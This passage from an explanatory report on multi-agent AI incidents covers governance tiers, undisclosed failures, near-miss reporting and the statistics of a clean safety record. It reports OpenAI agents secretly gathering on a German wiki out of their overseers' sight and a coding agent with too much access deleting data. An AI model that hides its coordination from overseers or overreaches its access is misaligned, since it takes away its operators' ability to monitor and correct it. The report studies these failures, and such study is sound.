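| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | The organisation knows where every agent came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow an agreed set of rules | A marketplace where companies' agents trade | The shared rules and whoever enforces them |
| Open environments | Nobody has central authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Whatever each side can verify, if anything |

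The tiers matter because a remedy available in one may not be available in the next. An insurer whose agents misread each other's notes can require them all to use a form with fixed fields. On a marketplace, it would have to persuade the operator or the other members to adopt the form. On the open internet, it could refuse to deal with any agent that didn't use the form, but couldn't make anyone else refuse too.

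The wiki episode, the British tests and the Hugging Face attack all involved agents under singular governance, where owners have the most control. That is worrying because OpenAI could in principle have isolated all its agents but failed to. But these cases are poor evidence about the other two tiers, where the agents would have different owners with competing interests.

A company can also move up a tier without deciding to. Suppose a shop designs a customer-service agent to talk to people, and a customer sends a personal agent to ask for a refund. Two agents with different owners are now negotiating, and the shop may not notice. Unplanned interaction between agents could therefore already be fairly common even if planned coordination is rare.

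### Failures that nobody reports

Incidents may also be missing from the record because nobody recognised or disclosed them. Good logs are largely enough to find the cause when one agent fails, but Reid and colleagues explain that when several are involved, someone may have to reconstruct a chain of actions afterwards, and there may be no single fault. If a purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs because a planning agent left out a decimal point, the company may well record it as a purchasing error.

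Public reports rarely contain enough detail to correct this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that reports of security incidents also cover how the agents were connected, what they communicated and which agent delegated work to which. With those details, an investigator could trace the missing decimal point back to the planning agent.

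The wiki episode shows that companies may also keep quiet about incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

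American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the episode. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission said it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. A report to a regulator doesn't necessarily appear in the public databases.

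Outsiders could reconstruct the episode only because the agents had used a public website. The wiki kept a history of its edits, and researchers in a group called the Nightingale Collective used it to restore the deleted pages. SiliconANGLE reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud service, and some agents had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then found more sites where agents had gathered. Volunteers could not have found the agents if they had met only on a company's private server.

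### Working safeguards or exaggerated risk

The list may also be short because safeguards prevent most failures, which would be less worrying. A check that stops a bad message before the next agent acts on it leaves no incident to report, and Kumar and colleagues note that sources seldom mention controls that worked. In 390 of their 487 records, the sources give no information about how any control performed. The registry therefore can't show whether safeguards explain the short list.

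Reports of near misses would help. Pilots and other aviation staff voluntarily send them to a system run by NASA. A similar system for agents could collect cases in which one agent passed on a false figure and another caught it. It would show which checks catch which errors, but not how often errors occur, because nobody would know how many went unreported. NASA gives the same warning about its own reports.

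The remaining explanation is that the risk is smaller than the theory suggests. Coding tools are the best evidence for this view, because they routinely run several agents together, which gives failures between agents many chances to occur. Yet well-known coding accidents such as the Replit deletion involved one agent with too much access. However, when one coding agent misleads another, the result usually looks like ordinary bad code, and a programmer who fixes it before release has no reason to report it. The coding record is therefore better evidence against disasters than against small failures.

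These explanations can all be true at once. The direct evidence is strongest for a lack of connections, since companies told Reid and colleagues that they rarely connect agents, and for nondisclosure, since the wiki episode went undisclosed for months. If a lack of connections is the main reason, incidents should become more common as companies connect more agents. If the main reason is poor attribution, investigators should find overlooked interactions when they re-examine old incidents.

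### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a regulator knew of 300 system-years of connected agents without a serious incident. A system-year is one multi-agent system running for one year, so 100 systems running for three years would be enough. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious incident in a given year. If every system has the same p and the incidents are independent, the chance of n system-years without one is

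(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 system-years, the limit is 3/300, or 1% a year. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, systems that failed 1% of the time each year would still show no failures over 300 system-years about one time in twenty.

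The true rate could be far below 1%, or zero. But if it were 1% a year and companies ran 50,000 such systems, they could expect about 500 serious incidents a year. To lower the upper limit from 1% to 0.01% a year, the regulator would need 30,000 system-years without an incident.

The calculation fails if the systems share a model. Suppose that a hidden fault in a model would strike every system running on it in the same year. A hundred systems on one model then provide only one test of that fault each year, not a hundred:

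| 100 systems observed for three years | Independent tests | Highest yearly rate consistent with no incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Every system fails independently | 300 | 1% |
| Ten systems on each of ten models | 30 | About 10% |
| All systems on one model | 3 | About 63% |

The last figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), because the approximation 3/n is accurate only for small rates. The 1% limit still applies to faults that affect one system at a time. But if the fault is in the shared model, three years without an incident are consistent with a yearly risk of more than half, and an incident would affect all 100 systems at once.

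A clean record is also evidence only about systems like those that produced it. If all 100 systems switched to a new model six months ago, only 50 system-years of the record come from the current version, and the limit rises to 6%. If their owners now let them deal with strangers' agents, there may be no relevant record. Years of safe operation inside insurance companies would be little evidence of how the same agents respond to a dishonest counterpart.

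Unreported incidents weaken the result further. If only one serious incident in ten became public, a record with no public incidents in 300 system-years would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 10% per system per year. The figure of 300 is hypothetical, because nobody has a reliable count of how many connected systems are running and for how long. Kumar and colleagues cite this gap as a reason not to calculate failure rates from their registry.
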